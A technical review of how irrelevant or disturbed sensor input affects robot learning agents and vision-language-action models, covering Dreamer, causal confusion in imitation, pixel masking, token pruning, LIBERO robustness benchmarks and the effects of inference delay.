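Some agents learn a model of the whole scene as well as how to act in it. Dreamer, an algorithm from 2020, learns a world model, a network that compresses each image into a short list of features and predicts how they will change. The world model also learns to reconstruct the image and estimate the reward from the same features. Dreamer then trains its policy on these predictions instead of in the simulator.

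In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained Dreamer on the cheetah task with world models of half, one and two times the usual size. Against a plain background, model size hardly affected the score. Against a complex one, all three models scored much worse, but the larger ones did better. The task requires the same information in both versions, so Fu and colleagues conclude that the background was using up the model's capacity. This conclusion is weaker if the agents were already close to the best possible score on the plain version, because a larger model could then have helped them only slightly.

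A model trained to redraw images can favor the background over a small object because the redrawing error counts every pixel equally. In an image of 84 by 84 pixels, a cup of 10 by 10 covers 100 of the 7,056 pixels, while a television of 40 by 25 covers 1,000. If the errors per pixel start out equal, halving the error on the television reduces the total error ten times as much as halving the error on the cup.

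Fu and colleagues therefore trained two world models that jointly reconstruct the image, each supplying part of it. The task model must also predict the reward, while the distractor model is penalized for retaining information that would help predict it. A further term trains the distractor model to reconstruct the whole image by itself, since otherwise it could learn nothing while the task model reconstructed everything. The policy receives only the task model's features.

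This method beat Dreamer on three control tasks with driving videos in the background, and on a task of pushing a blue block among similar blocks, where Dreamer sometimes mistook a yellow distractor for the blue one. But the method needs careful tuning. If the distractor model takes over the redrawing, the task model loses information the policy needs, and the right balance between the two models differed between the control tasks. Agents trained against random noise also did poorly when natural videos replaced it.

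The effect of an irrelevant background also depends on the training objective. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* added ten coloured circles, newly generated at every step, to the background of the fruit-catching game. This widened the performance gap between an encoder trained to identify the agent's actions, which can fail to represent the fruit, and one trained to predict what follows from each action, which continued to support good play. The predictive encoder loses nothing by leaving out the circles because they are unpredictable. Dreamer, by contrast, must reconstruct the background whether or not it is predictable.

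### One extra light on the dashboard

A single extra piece of information can also make a network perform worse, even when the network has enough capacity to process it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive by copying a person. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard covered. Both networks match the recordings closely, but the one that sees the dashboard drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking and not its cause.

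A network that makes this mistake can still score well on the recordings. Suppose the driver brakes once a minute for two seconds, and the network chooses an action 20 times a second. If the network uses the light to repeat the driver's previous action, it is wrong only at the steps where braking starts and ends. That is 2 errors in 1,200 steps, or 99.8% accuracy. On the road, the network's own actions control the light. The brake is off at the start, so the light is off too, and the network never brakes.

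de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by showing imitators the previous action in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the control tasks, the comparison policies received random noise in its place, so both groups had the same number of inputs and differed only in what one of them contained. All the policies reached almost zero error on recordings held back from training. Those that saw the previous action then needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In the game Pong, they predicted the expert's moves more accurately than the comparison policies and still scored lower.

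They also reprint driving results that Wang and others obtained in the video game GTA V. All the networks received overhead images, and some also received a record of the car's recent path. Networks given the record fitted held-out recordings better, but those without it drove 1.9 times as far, with 1.3 interventions rather than 2.9 and 3.4 collisions rather than 6.5, although collision counts varied widely. Ordinary overfitting would have worsened the fit to the held-out recordings, so causal confusion is the likelier explanation.

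Covering the dashboard works only if the engineer knows that the light is the problem. To find out automatically, de Haan and colleagues split the observation into $n$ factors, each of which may or may not influence the expert, giving $2^n$ possible masks. They train one network on all the masks, hiding a random selection of factors each time and giving the network the mask as an input. The agent then tries different masks in the environment, and a linear regression estimates how much each factor adds to the score. Alternatively, the expert provides the correct action in situations where the masks lead to the most disagreement between the network's actions.

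Trying masks in the environment is risky with a real car, since some of them will hide pedestrians. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids this by dealing only with the previous action and learning entirely from recordings. It also criticizes earlier demonstrations for using simplified environments with the misleading input added on purpose. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues instead let the engineer choose the state in which each attempt starts, and they need neither a reward nor further answers from the expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their algorithm never hides an input that influences the expert. They tested it on two simple control systems, a pole on a cart and a reaching arm.

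### Learning which pixels to hide

MaDi learns its mask from the reward alone. A small network in front of the policy multiplies every pixel by a number between 0 and 1, adding about 0.2% to the number of parameters. This network trains on the error of the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward. Hiding an object the task depends on, such as a cup, makes those estimates worse, so the network learns to leave it visible.

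The mask learns to hide the television because its training images vary. The agent replays old images during training, and half the time Grooten and colleagues blend them with random photographs. An irrelevant pixel then changes from one replay to the next while the correct estimate stays the same, and darkening that pixel removes the variation. On the hard set of video backgrounds, a standard agent averaged 175, and adding the mask without blending raised this to only 183. An earlier method that uses blending without a mask reached 481, and the combination reached 664. Nearly all the mask's benefit therefore depended on the blending.

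Grooten and colleagues also trained a real UR5 industrial arm, without transfer from a simulator. The arm had to approach a red dot on a monitor, using a camera at its tip. They trained it with a white background, then tested it with five videos playing behind the dot. Near the end of each attempt, MaDi earned 0.74 reward per step with the videos, compared with 0.47 for the blending method and 0.32 for the standard agent.

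MaDi also scored higher on the white background, with 1.95 against 1.18 and 1.38. It kept 38% of its reward when the videos started, about the same as the blending method's 40%. On this arm, then, the mask improved general performance more than it improved resistance to distraction. With every method, the arm moved more slowly towards the dot when a video was playing. Training directly on the videos worked badly in preliminary trials, both in simulation and on the arm. Grooten and colleagues think agents need some clean images before they can learn to deal with distractions.

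A mask computed from a colour image can become inaccurate when the colours change. In *DeGuV*, Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025) instead compute the mask from the depth image, then apply it to the colour image. They trained a simulated Franka arm on four tasks, then changed the textures, colours and brightness. DeGuV kept 82.5% of its training performance on average, compared with 41% to 56% for five other methods, including MaDi. When lifting a cube in the hardest setting, DeGuV scored 227 and MaDi scored 23. In one example, DeGuV's mask left 16% of the image visible, while MaDi's left 54% to 76%.

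These tests favor the method because repainting a simulated wall doesn't change its depth image. Real depth images have holes and noise, so Pham and colleagues smoothed the readings and filled the holes before running the policy on a real Franka arm. The masked images from the arm resembled those from the simulator. They present this as a demonstration of feasibility and give no success rate. MaDi's results on the UR5 are therefore the stronger evidence for masking on real hardware, although they come from one arm and one reaching task.

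### Dropping visual tokens from a large model

VLAs offer another place to remove detail. Such a model produces each movement as one or more action tokens, and for each it assigns weights, called attention, to the visual tokens and the words of the instruction. A token with a high weight has more influence on the movement. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DTP*, suspected that VLAs give too much weight to the wrong parts of the image. Their method, Distracting Token Pruning, works on a finished model without retraining it:

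1. It measures how strongly the words of the instruction attend to each visual token, averaging over selected layers of the network. After smoothing this map and reducing the weight of the corners, it marks the $k$ highest-scoring tokens as the important region.
2. It lets the model generate an action token and records how much attention that token pays to every visual token, giving more weight to layers that attend more to the image.
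3. It finds the highest attention value inside the important region, $a_m$, and removes every token outside the region whose attention exceeds $\tau a_m$, where $\tau$ is a tolerance chosen for each model. The model then generates the action again without the removed tokens.

If $a_m$ is 0.04 and $\tau$ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.02. The method then removes a patch of television with attention 0.03 but keeps a patch of blank wall with attention 0.001, although the wall is no more relevant. It thus removes irrelevant patches that receive too much attention and leaves most of the irrelevant input in place. For Nora, one of the three VLAs tested, it removes at most 2 of 64 visual tokens. Unlike pruning methods designed for speed, it also adds computation, because the model has to generate actions twice.

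All the tests took place in simulation. On SIMPLER, a simulated benchmark for policies meant for real robots, the success rates for a WidowX arm without and with pruning were as follows:

| Model | Spoon on towel | Carrot on plate | Green block on yellow block | Eggplant in basket | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 12.5% → 25.0% | 20.8% → 33.3% | 25.0% → 29.2% | 58.3% → 62.5% | 29.2% → 37.5% |
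| Nora | 16.7% → 20.8% | 4.2% → 4.2% | 4.2% → 12.5% | 0.0% → 8.3% | 6.2% → 11.5% |
| UniVLA | 70.8% → 75.0% | 70.8% → 75.0% | 33.3% → 45.8% | 100% → 100% | 68.7% → 74.0% |

SIMPLER also includes tasks for a second arm, the Google Robot, in scenes matched to real photographs and in scenes with varied lighting and backgrounds:

| Model | Pick up can, matched | Move object near another, matched | Pick up can, varied | Move object near another, varied |
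|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 83.3% → 86.7% | 75.4% → 77.1% | 90.2% → 90.2% | 68.7% → 70.7% |
| Nora | 53.7% → 54.7% | 43.8% → 45.0% | 56.0% → 56.7% | 44.7% → 47.0% |

On LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, Nora improved most on LIBERO-10, the hardest set, where its score rose from 69.6% to 76.2%. Its score also rose from 85.8% to 88.4% on tasks with different goals, from 76.0% to 77.4% on tasks with different objects, and from 92.8% to 93.0% on spatial tasks.

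Every WidowX success rate is a multiple of 1/24, which suggests 24 attempts per task. In that case, the three models together succeeded in 100 of 288 attempts without pruning and 118 of 288 with it. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. The consistency across benchmarks is more persuasive, since pruning improved 21 of 24 results and made none worse. But Li and colleagues chose the settings for each model empirically, which would favour the method if those settings suited the test tasks. Pruning also made some steps within tasks worse. SpatialVLA grasped the green block in 54% of attempts with pruning and 71% without, although it stacked the block slightly more often with pruning.

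### Whether a gain from removal proves overload

A policy that improves when it receives less input looks overloaded. But any policy that works with the reduced input is also available to a robot with the full input, which could simply ignore the rest. Let $V$ be the full set of visual tokens, $V'$ the part that a fixed rule keeps, and $J$ the expected return. If computing time is free and the network can represent any policy, then

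$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi; V) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi'} J(\pi'; V').$$

Removing detail from the input can never raise the best result that any policy could achieve. When it improves a particular policy's result, that policy was using its input badly, either because the network is too small to handle all of it or because training gave it the wrong weights. The gains from Distracting Token Pruning can't come from faster computation, since the method makes each model slower.

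As a control, Li and colleagues removed tokens at random from outside the important region, and performance fell. Average success on the WidowX tasks dropped from 29.2% to 17.7% for SpatialVLA, from 6.2% to 5.2% for Nora and from 68.7% to 62.5% for UniVLA. Part of the drop may have occurred because the models had never trained with tokens missing, and the outside region may contain something useful, such as part of the arm. Still, reducing the input was not enough by itself to help these VLAs. The tokens also had to be chosen quite precisely. Without the smoothing and corner adjustment in the first step, none of the three models improved on its original average.

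The pattern fits misplaced attention better than overload. Li and colleagues also found that all three models paid more attention to the unimportant region in failed attempts than in successful ones, most clearly in the middle of an attempt, when the gripper begins to handle the object. Misplaced attention may cause the model to miss the block, but the failure could also cause the misplaced attention, because a block that has rolled away leaves the model with an unfamiliar scene and no obvious region to attend to.

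Dreamer on the cheetah task is the best evidence for real overload, because a larger model recovered some of the lost performance, but the load came from an objective that required the model to reconstruct every pixel. Running the same comparison on VLAs would help distinguish limited capacity from badly learned attention. Engineers could train one design at several sizes, with and without varied backgrounds, and then apply pruning to each model. If pruning helped less as the model grew, that would point to limited capacity, whereas if its benefit disappeared with more varied training at the same size, that would point to badly learned attention.

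## Experiments that disturb the sensor input of trained robot models

Token pruning changes which parts of the image a trained VLA can use. Other researchers leave the model unchanged and alter its sensor input, for example by blurring the image, turning the camera or putting extra objects on the table. Much of this work uses LIBERO, one of the simulated benchmarks from the pruning tests. If too much input were the main problem, adding objects should reduce these models' performance more than hiding part of the image.

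### The same task with one thing changed

LIBERO simulates a Franka Panda arm, with one camera facing the workspace and another on the wrist. Its four standard suites have ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite, the arm must put a black bowl on a plate, identifying the right bowl from a description of its location. In the Object suite, it puts groceries in a basket. The Goal suite includes opening a drawer and turning on a stove, and LIBERO-10 has longer tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. A program in the simulator checks whether each attempt has succeeded.

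The researchers run a policy from a fixed starting arrangement, then run it again from the same arrangement with one disturbance added. Both runs use the same task, so task difficulty affects both success rates equally. The disturbance is the only initial difference, but its effects can spread because each movement changes the next image.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven publicly available VLAs with 22 disturbances. Ten affect the images, four the instruction, three the proprioception, three the movement commands and two the scene itself. Each model completed 13,200 disturbed runs (40 tasks × 22 disturbances × 3 strengths × 5 random seeds) and 200 undisturbed ones, for a total of 93,800 runs across all models. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed runs and 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. Undisturbed success was a poor predictor of success under disturbance.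 GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored 95% without disturbance, but averaged 57% and 50% with it.

Chen and colleagues compare disturbances by dividing each model's success rate under a disturbance by its success rate without one. On average, the models kept 33% of their success rate when a polygon covered part of the image, 39% with noise in the reported hand position, 46% with motion blur and 78% with extra objects in the scene. Individual models differed widely. Under motion blur, TBD-VLA kept more than two thirds of its success rate and UniVLA kept 2%.

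These figures suggest that extra objects are among the least harmful disturbances. But some of the other results are hard to believe, and a second benchmark gives reason to doubt the size of the losses.

### Changing the robot instead of the scene

In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same but changed the robot's setup, which drifts on real robots as people bump cameras and parts wear down. They varied eleven properties at five levels of severity and ran nine VLAs 500 times on each combination of suite, property and severity, for a total of 881,500 attempts. Across the eight models that ran on every suite, the success rate was 93.2% with the normal setup and fell to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% as the severity rose.

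At the middle severity, the properties differed widely:

| Change | Size at middle severity | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the external camera | 20° around the workspace, 1.2 times nearer or farther | 44.8% |
| Orientation of the external camera | 10° | 59.6% |
| Position of the robot's base | 5 cm and 10° | 69.2% |
| Camera-to-arm calibration | movements rotated by 10° | 75.2% |
| Field of view of the external camera | 8° wider or narrower | 77.7% |
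| Control rate | 50 steps per second instead of 20 | 78.6% |
| Table height | 4 cm | 84.6% |
| Size of the gripper pads | 15% | 84.6% |
| Mounting of the wrist camera | 4° and 10 mm | 89.0% |
| Strength of movement commands | 20% | 90.8% |
| Noise in the reported hand position | 10 mm and 2° | 93.1% |

The order partly reflects how large Cui and colleagues made each change, since degrees of camera movement and centimetres of table height have no common scale. The order also changes at higher severities. At the fourth level, slowing control to 5 steps per second did the most damage, and at the fifth, rotating the movements was slightly worse than moving the camera.

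Moving a camera can put an object the robot needs out of view. To check for this, Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations under every camera change and looked for the objects each task requires. In 5% of the attempts with a changed camera, at least one required object was almost never visible to that camera, which is too few to explain the losses. For example, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the Goal suite fell to 23% at the fourth severity level of camera position change, although every object it needed remained visible, in a different place in the image and from a different angle.

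Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so such large numbers of attempts can make the results look more precise than they are. Cui and colleagues allow for this and get a 95% confidence interval of 74.2% to 78.9% for the success rate at the middle severity. Treating the 168,000 attempts as independent would give an interval of 76.5% to 76.9%, about a twelfth as wide. The 93,800 runs by Chen and colleagues cover the same 40 tasks, so the same caution applies to them.

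### Large losses from tiny disturbances

The mildest changes to the robot's setup lowered success rates by less than two percentage points on average, but the mildest disturbances in LIBERO-MOR lowered them far more. The VLA π0.5 succeeded in 97% of undisturbed runs, but in only 60.5% to 76% under the mildest version of each of the 22 disturbances. Changing the strength of the light by a tenth reduced its success rate to 74%, and errors of about half a degree in the reported joint angles reduced it to 76%. Compressing the images to JPEG quality 90, a change most people would struggle to notice, reduced it to 74.5%. The same compression lowered the success rates of six of the seven models by 22 to 34 percentage points.

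The other benchmark tested two of the same models with some closely similar disturbances. When Chen and colleagues turned the camera by up to 5 degrees and moved it by up to a centimetre, π0.5 fell from 97% to 68.5% and OpenVLA-OFT from 92.5% to 58.5%. When Cui and colleagues turned the camera by 5 degrees, π0.5 went from 96.9% to 96.8% and OpenVLA-OFT from 96.6% to about 93%. π0.5 still scored 95% when they moved the camera 5 degrees around the workspace. The disturbances don't match exactly, but a centimetre of camera movement is unlikely to explain the difference between the two benchmarks' results.

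The published time limit doesn't account for the drop in success. Chen and colleagues report stopping every run, disturbed or not, after 220 steps, or 11 seconds at LIBERO's usual rate. If the limit had applied only to the disturbed runs, nearly all the long tasks might have failed, leaving success at about 75%, or three suites out of four. That would fit π0.5's scores of 74% to 76% under six of the mildest disturbances, but not the 93% it reached with five extra objects on the table.

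The results for extra objects point to the same problem. π0.5 succeeded in 75.5% of runs with one extra object, 82% with three and 93% with five. Chen and colleagues suggest that small reversals of this kind could come from chance, from particular tasks or from lucky effects on the arm's path, but 35 more successes in 200 attempts with five objects than with one is not a small difference. It is more likely that something other than the extra object lowered the success rate in the one-object runs.

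If this unexplained loss is about the same at every strength of a disturbance, comparing the strongest version with the mildest mostly removes it. The following averages cover five of the models: GR00T-N1.7, OpenVLA-OFT, TBD-VLA, UniVLA and π0.5.

| Disturbance | Mildest to strongest setting | Success, mildest | Success, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra objects | 1 to 5 objects | 68.9% | 77.2% |
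| Change in brightness | 0.1 to 0.75 | 64.6% | 62.4% |
| Random noise in the image | standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.05 | 65.4% | 58.1% |
| Splashes of liquid in the image | 5% to 36% of the image | 56.7% | 38.7% |
| Camera moved and turned | up to 1 cm and 5°, to up to 5 cm and 15° | 60.5% | 32.8% |
| Motion blur | 5 to 15 pixels | 50.7% | 24.2% |
| Image out of focus | blur of 0.5 to 4 pixels | 65.8% | 21.0% |
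| Noise in the reported hand position | 1 cm and 5°, to 5 cm and 15° | 58.4% | 20.5% |
| Part of the image covered | 10% to 40% of the image | 48.1% | 15.3% |

By this comparison, blur, a moved camera and a covered image remain very harmful, and extra objects do no measurable harm. The models kept 78% of their undisturbed success when extra objects were present, but this figure probably overstates the harm the objects did. A loss that varied with the type of disturbance would weaken the comparison, but the loss would have to vary a great deal to reverse the order.

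### Noise in the reported hand position

The two benchmarks' results differ most for noise in the arm's position and orientation readings. At LIBERO-RIG's strongest setting, the position has a typical error of 5 centimetres along each axis and the orientation a typical error of 8 degrees, yet π0.5 succeeded in 96.8% of attempts, compared with 96.9% without noise. In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 succeeded in 31% of attempts with the same position error and an orientation error of 15 degrees.

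A robot's policy may receive the hand position as part of its observation. The controller, the program that carries out each movement command, also uses this position to work out how the joints should turn. Cui and colleagues add noise only to the policy's copy, so the controller still reads the true position and the arm moves as commanded.

Noise in this copy had little effect on most of the eight models. It can't affect NORA and MolmoAct, which never receive the copy. At the strongest setting, four others lost less than two points and π0 lost four. X-VLA fell much further, from 97.6% to 77.7%. Most of these models output a small movement relative to the hand's current position, whereas X-VLA outputs a target position in space and therefore needs the hand's current position.

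Cui and colleagues then added the same noise to the controller's estimate, using OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial suite. With errors of 2, 5, 10 and 20 millimetres, the model's success rate was 99%, 98%, 89% and 47%, respectively. When only the policy's copy of the estimate contained these errors, the success rate never fell below 96%.

The conflict probably arose because the noise reached the controller as well as the policy. Chen and colleagues describe the noise as a change to the policy's input, but their specification lists it as entering at the robot's state, and lists missing proprioception as entering at the sensor. When they replaced all proprioceptive input with zeros, π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 and UniVLA succeeded in 70.5%, 64.5% and 55% of runs, no worse than under many of the mildest disturbances. The strongest hand-position noise reduced the same models to 31%, 16.5% and 11%. A model that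 can work without proprioceptive input is unlikely to fail this often just because that input is wrong. This explanation is an inference from the results, though, and plausible but wrong values might instead disrupt a model more than zeros do.

OpenVLA-OFT fits this pattern less well. It succeeded in only 6.5% of runs when its proprioceptive input was all zeros, but in 97% of attempts on the Spatial suite when Cui and colleagues gave it random or frozen hand positions. An input of all zeros may be unlike anything in its training data, whereas a frozen position is at least a possible one. The effect of removing proprioception can therefore depend on what replaces it.

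On a real arm, a faulty joint encoder would mislead both the policy and the controller. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their test understates this fault by design.

### Clutter compared with lost information

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models, several of them variants of one another, with seven kinds of change. The average success rates were as follows, with OpenVLA-OFT shown separately:

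| Change | Average of ten models | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 97.1% |
| Background textures | 67.5% | 92.4% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65.3% | 81.5% |
| Lighting | 61.0% | 85.8% |
| Objects added or moved | 60.9% | 77.1% |
| Blur, fog and other image noise | 50.8% | 76.7% |
| Starting position of the arm | 30.5% | 37.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 28.5% | 59.7% |

Some of the camera changes were extreme, such as doubling the camera's distance from the scene. The results for objects are more informative because Fei and colleagues tested adding objects separately from moving the object the arm had to handle. For five of the models, added objects reduced success only slightly. Moving the target object caused a large drop in success.

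Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorized where objects stood in training. In another test, they changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, and success fell almost to zero. One model told to pick up the butter still picked up the alphabet soup, as in the original task. Memorization may also explain why extra objects do so little harm. A new jar beside the soup should not divert a policy that reaches for the soup's position in training, but that policy would fail if the soup were moved.

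More input can also make a model more robust. Fei and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a variant that lacked the wrist camera. When the external camera moved, the model with both cameras succeeded in 59.7% of attempts and the variant in 16.8%. The researchers also blacked out the external camera for three models that used both. With only the wrist camera, these models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts, but success fell to nearly zero when both cameras were black.

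These results suggest that lost or displaced information harms the performance of VLAs more than added clutter does. Blur and covered images remove information about the target. A moved camera mostly leaves the information in the image, but the model hasn't learned to use it from the new viewpoint. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional recordings, which included other viewpoints, its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Its success rate with a changed starting position of the arm, which the new recordings didn't include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

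The evidence doesn't show that clutter is always harmless. Chen and colleagues placed their extra objects so that they didn't collide with anything, but a cereal box in front of the bowl would add clutter and also remove information by hiding the bowl. There is also no way to say how many extra objects are equivalent to covering 40% of an image. Irrelevant words can do far more damage than irrelevant objects. When Chen and colleagues added a single distracting clause to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 0.5% of runs and AVA-VLA in 1.5%, while the other five models kept 60% to 73% of their undisturbed success rates.

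Removing distracting detail from the images helps little. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested BYOVLA, which uses large vision-language models to find irrelevant regions that a policy is sensitive to and paint over them. It raised the success rate by 22.3 percentage points when some pixels were dead, but by only 4.0 points on average across all the visual disturbances. It did not change the success rate when the instruction or the movements were disturbed.

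VLAs also appear much less sensitive to backgrounds than the agents of 2021, which lost half their score when a faint video played in the background. Large-scale pretraining may explain part of this difference, but it isn't enough on its own. OpenVLA was pretrained on more than 970,000 recordings of robots, and Fei and colleagues credit diverse training data for part of the robustness they found. Yet in their tests, new background textures reduced OpenVLA's score from 76.5% to 25.3%, while a variant that started from the same pretrained model and also used only the external camera fell only from 95.3% to 92.5%. The two differ in how they were adapted to LIBERO and in how they produce movements, so at least one of these differences must matter a great deal. The older agents also faced moving videos instead of still textures, and learned by trial and error instead of copying demonstrations.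 No experiment has separated these possible causes.

### From a simulated arm to a physical one

Nearly all of these results come from simulated disturbances of a simulated Franka arm. The objects in LIBERO stay still unless the arm moves them, so a policy that reacts slowly or makes a mistake can often try again. A person's hand entering the scene, or a cup sliding off a tilted tray, would leave less room for error. The tests also change one thing at a time, while a real robot may have a loose camera, a dim lamp and a smudged lens all at once.

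Fei and colleagues examined combinations by running OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of disturbances, 2,000 times for each condition. Let $s_{00}$ be its success rate without disturbance, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one disturbance or the other, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. They define the gap between the expected and the actual result as a covariance among successful runs, which simplifies to

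$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}.$$

This is negative exactly when

$$\frac{s_{11}}{s_{00}} < \frac{s_{10}}{s_{00}} \times \frac{s_{01}}{s_{00}}.$$

A negative gap means that the two disturbances together do more harm than they would if their effects were independent. Fei and colleagues found consistently negative gaps, in line with the 2021 results for much smaller agents. Testing disturbances one at a time therefore tends to overestimate how well a robot copes when several occur together.

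There is much less evidence from a physical robot. Guo and colleagues trained π0 further to make it robust. The training penalizes the model if its movements change when a disturbance alters the input but not the task, and it also prepares the model for the most harmful small errors in its own movements. An algorithm tracks which disturbance currently does the most harm and selects it for more practice. In LIBERO, this raised π0's average success under 17 disturbances by 12.6 percentage points.

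They then compared the two models on a real FR5 arm under four kinds of disturbance. The robust version's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than ordinary π0's with 25 training demonstrations, and 30 points higher with 100. Training against disturbances can therefore make a large difference on hardware, especially when data are scarce. Part of the advantage with 25 demonstrations may be that the extra training made better use of so few examples, which would also help without any disturbance. The overall gains also don't separate clutter from lost information, so how the two compare on a physical arm remains unknown.

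## Timing experiments: too much input to process in time

LIBERO normally pauses the simulation while a model computes, so the plate stays where it was in the last image, and slow computation makes a run take longer without changing its outcome. On a real table, a person may slide the plate away before the network has finished. Because of this pause, the tests with blurred images and extra objects couldn't show whether a robot receives more input than it can process in time.

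### From the camera to the motor

Suppose an arm reaches for a cup that someone is pushing along the table. The cup keeps moving while the robot processes each image and responds. The camera first collects light for perhaps 10 milliseconds, then sends the image to the computer. An uncompressed colour image of 1280 by 720 pixels contains 22 million bits, which take 22 milliseconds to cross a link that carries a billion bits per second, or 66 milliseconds if three cameras share the link. The vision encoder, the first part of a VLA, turns the image into visual tokens. The rest of the network combines these tokens with the instruction and computes the movements. The command then waits for the robot's next control step, and the motor takes a moment to respond.

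A backlog increases the delay. If a camera sends 30 images per second and the computer needs 50 milliseconds for each, it finishes only 20 per second. After ten seconds, 100 images are waiting and the robot is acting on one that is more than 3 seconds old. Engineers can prevent the backlog by keeping only the newest image. The robot then misses a third of the images, but its delay stops growing.

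The experiments below vary only the time spent on inference (running the network) and on sending data to a remote computer, so a real robot's total delay would be longer. Inference time alone differs greatly between systems. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) measured 405 milliseconds for SmolVLA, a small VLA, on an RTX 3090 graphics card. *FlashVLA* (Li, Tang and Liu, 2026) measured 46 milliseconds for the larger π0.5 with two cameras on the newer RTX 4090, after optimizing the software.

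### How computation grows with the input

A typical VLA cuts each camera image into 256 tokens, according to *Bridging the Semantic-Action Gap in Visual Token Pruning for Efficient VLA Inference* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The number stays the same however busy the scene is.

By contrast, if a tracker compares every pedestrian in the new image with every pedestrian it was already following, 10 people require 100 comparisons and 50 require 2,500. A program that handles each lidar echo separately has more work when more of the laser pulses hit something. Agouzoul lists input complexity, network conditions and graphics processor scheduling among the reasons delay varies on real robots, but kept the delay fixed within each test.

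In a VLA with $n$ tokens of $w$ numbers each, one layer of a standard transformer needs roughly

$$24nw^2 + 4n^2w$$

arithmetic operations. The first term covers the work on each token separately, and the second covers attention, which compares every token with every other. Doubling $n$ therefore doubles the first term and quadruples the second. With 512 tokens and $w = 4096$, a common width for models with 7 billion parameters, attention accounts for only 2% of the operations. At 1,024 tokens it accounts for 4%, and the layer's total has grown by a factor of 2.04.

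Inference time grows more slowly than the number of images, because part of the model's work doesn't depend on how many there are. π0.5, for example, starts each action chunk as random numbers and refines it in ten steps, however many images it receives. In *FlashVLA*, adding a third camera gave π0.5 50% more images but raised its inference time by only 21%, from 45.8 to 55.4 milliseconds.

### Delay in control steps

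A robot executes its actions at a fixed rate, so researchers often express delay as a number of control steps:

$$d = \left\lfloor \frac{\delta}{\Delta t} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\delta$ is the inference time, $\Delta t$ is the time between control steps, and the brackets mean rounding down. At 20 steps per second, $\Delta t$ is 50 milliseconds, and an inference time of 200 milliseconds gives $d = 4$. A hand moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 10 centimetres in that time.

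Agouzoul applies this formula to estimated delays for the VLA π0 at 50 steps per second:

| Where the model runs | Delay | Control steps |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 beside the robot | 31.1 ms | 1 |
| Jetson Thor computer on the robot | 52.6 ms | 2 |
| B100 server nearby, over 4G | 73.0 ms | 3 |
| B100 server in a distant data centre, over 4G | 273.4 ms | 13 |

Rounding down understates the delay, since a chunk that arrives between two control steps has to wait for the second. *VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rounds up instead. At 20 steps per second, adding a third camera then increases π0.5's delay from one step to two, although inference takes less than 10 milliseconds longer.

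### Pausing or acting on an old image

A robot can stand still or keep moving while the network computes. Wen and colleagues compare three schedules. Let $H$ be the number of actions the robot executes from each chunk and $L$ the delay in control steps.

In synchronous execution, the robot carries out $H$ actions, takes a new image and holds still for $L$ steps while the network computes the next chunk of actions. In asynchronous execution, it continues with the old chunk during the computation, then skips the first $L$ actions of the new chunk because their time has passed. The "lazy" version starts each computation just early enough for the new chunk to arrive when the robot has finished its $H$ actions. The "continuous" version starts a new computation as soon as the last one ends, so the robot executes only $L$ actions from each chunk.

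The average observation staleness, in control steps, is

$$\bar{s}_{\text{sync}} = \bar{s}_{\text{lazy}} = L + \frac{H-1}{2}, \qquad \bar{s}_{\text{cont}} = L + \frac{L-1}{2} = \frac{3L-1}{2}.$$

The first action from a chunk is already $L$ steps behind its image, and each later one is a step further behind. With $H = 5$ and 20 steps per second, the averages are:

| Inference delay | Synchronous or lazy | Continuous |
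|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 100 ms | – |
| 50 ms | 150 ms | 50 ms |
| 100 ms | 200 ms | 125 ms |
| 200 ms | 300 ms | 275 ms |

If a robot executes five actions from each image, it acts on images that are 100 milliseconds old on average, even with an infinitely fast computer. Continuous updating greatly reduces this delay when inference is fast, though it requires many more computations. It hardly reduces the delay when inference takes 200 milliseconds.

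### Reaching for things that move

To measure the effect of these delays, Wen and colleagues adapted four LIBERO tasks so that a target moves along a closed path at a constant speed of 0.1 to 20 centimetres per second. The arm drops a packet of cream cheese into a moving basket (release), puts a bowl on a moving plate (set-down), takes a bowl off a moving cabinet (grasping), or opens a drawer in a moving cabinet. The researchers tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2 at inference delays from 0 to 250 milliseconds, with 200 attempts per result. All three models succeed in about 97% of attempts in the original static scenes. Pauses didn't count towards the time limit, so a slow model could make as many movements as a fast one.

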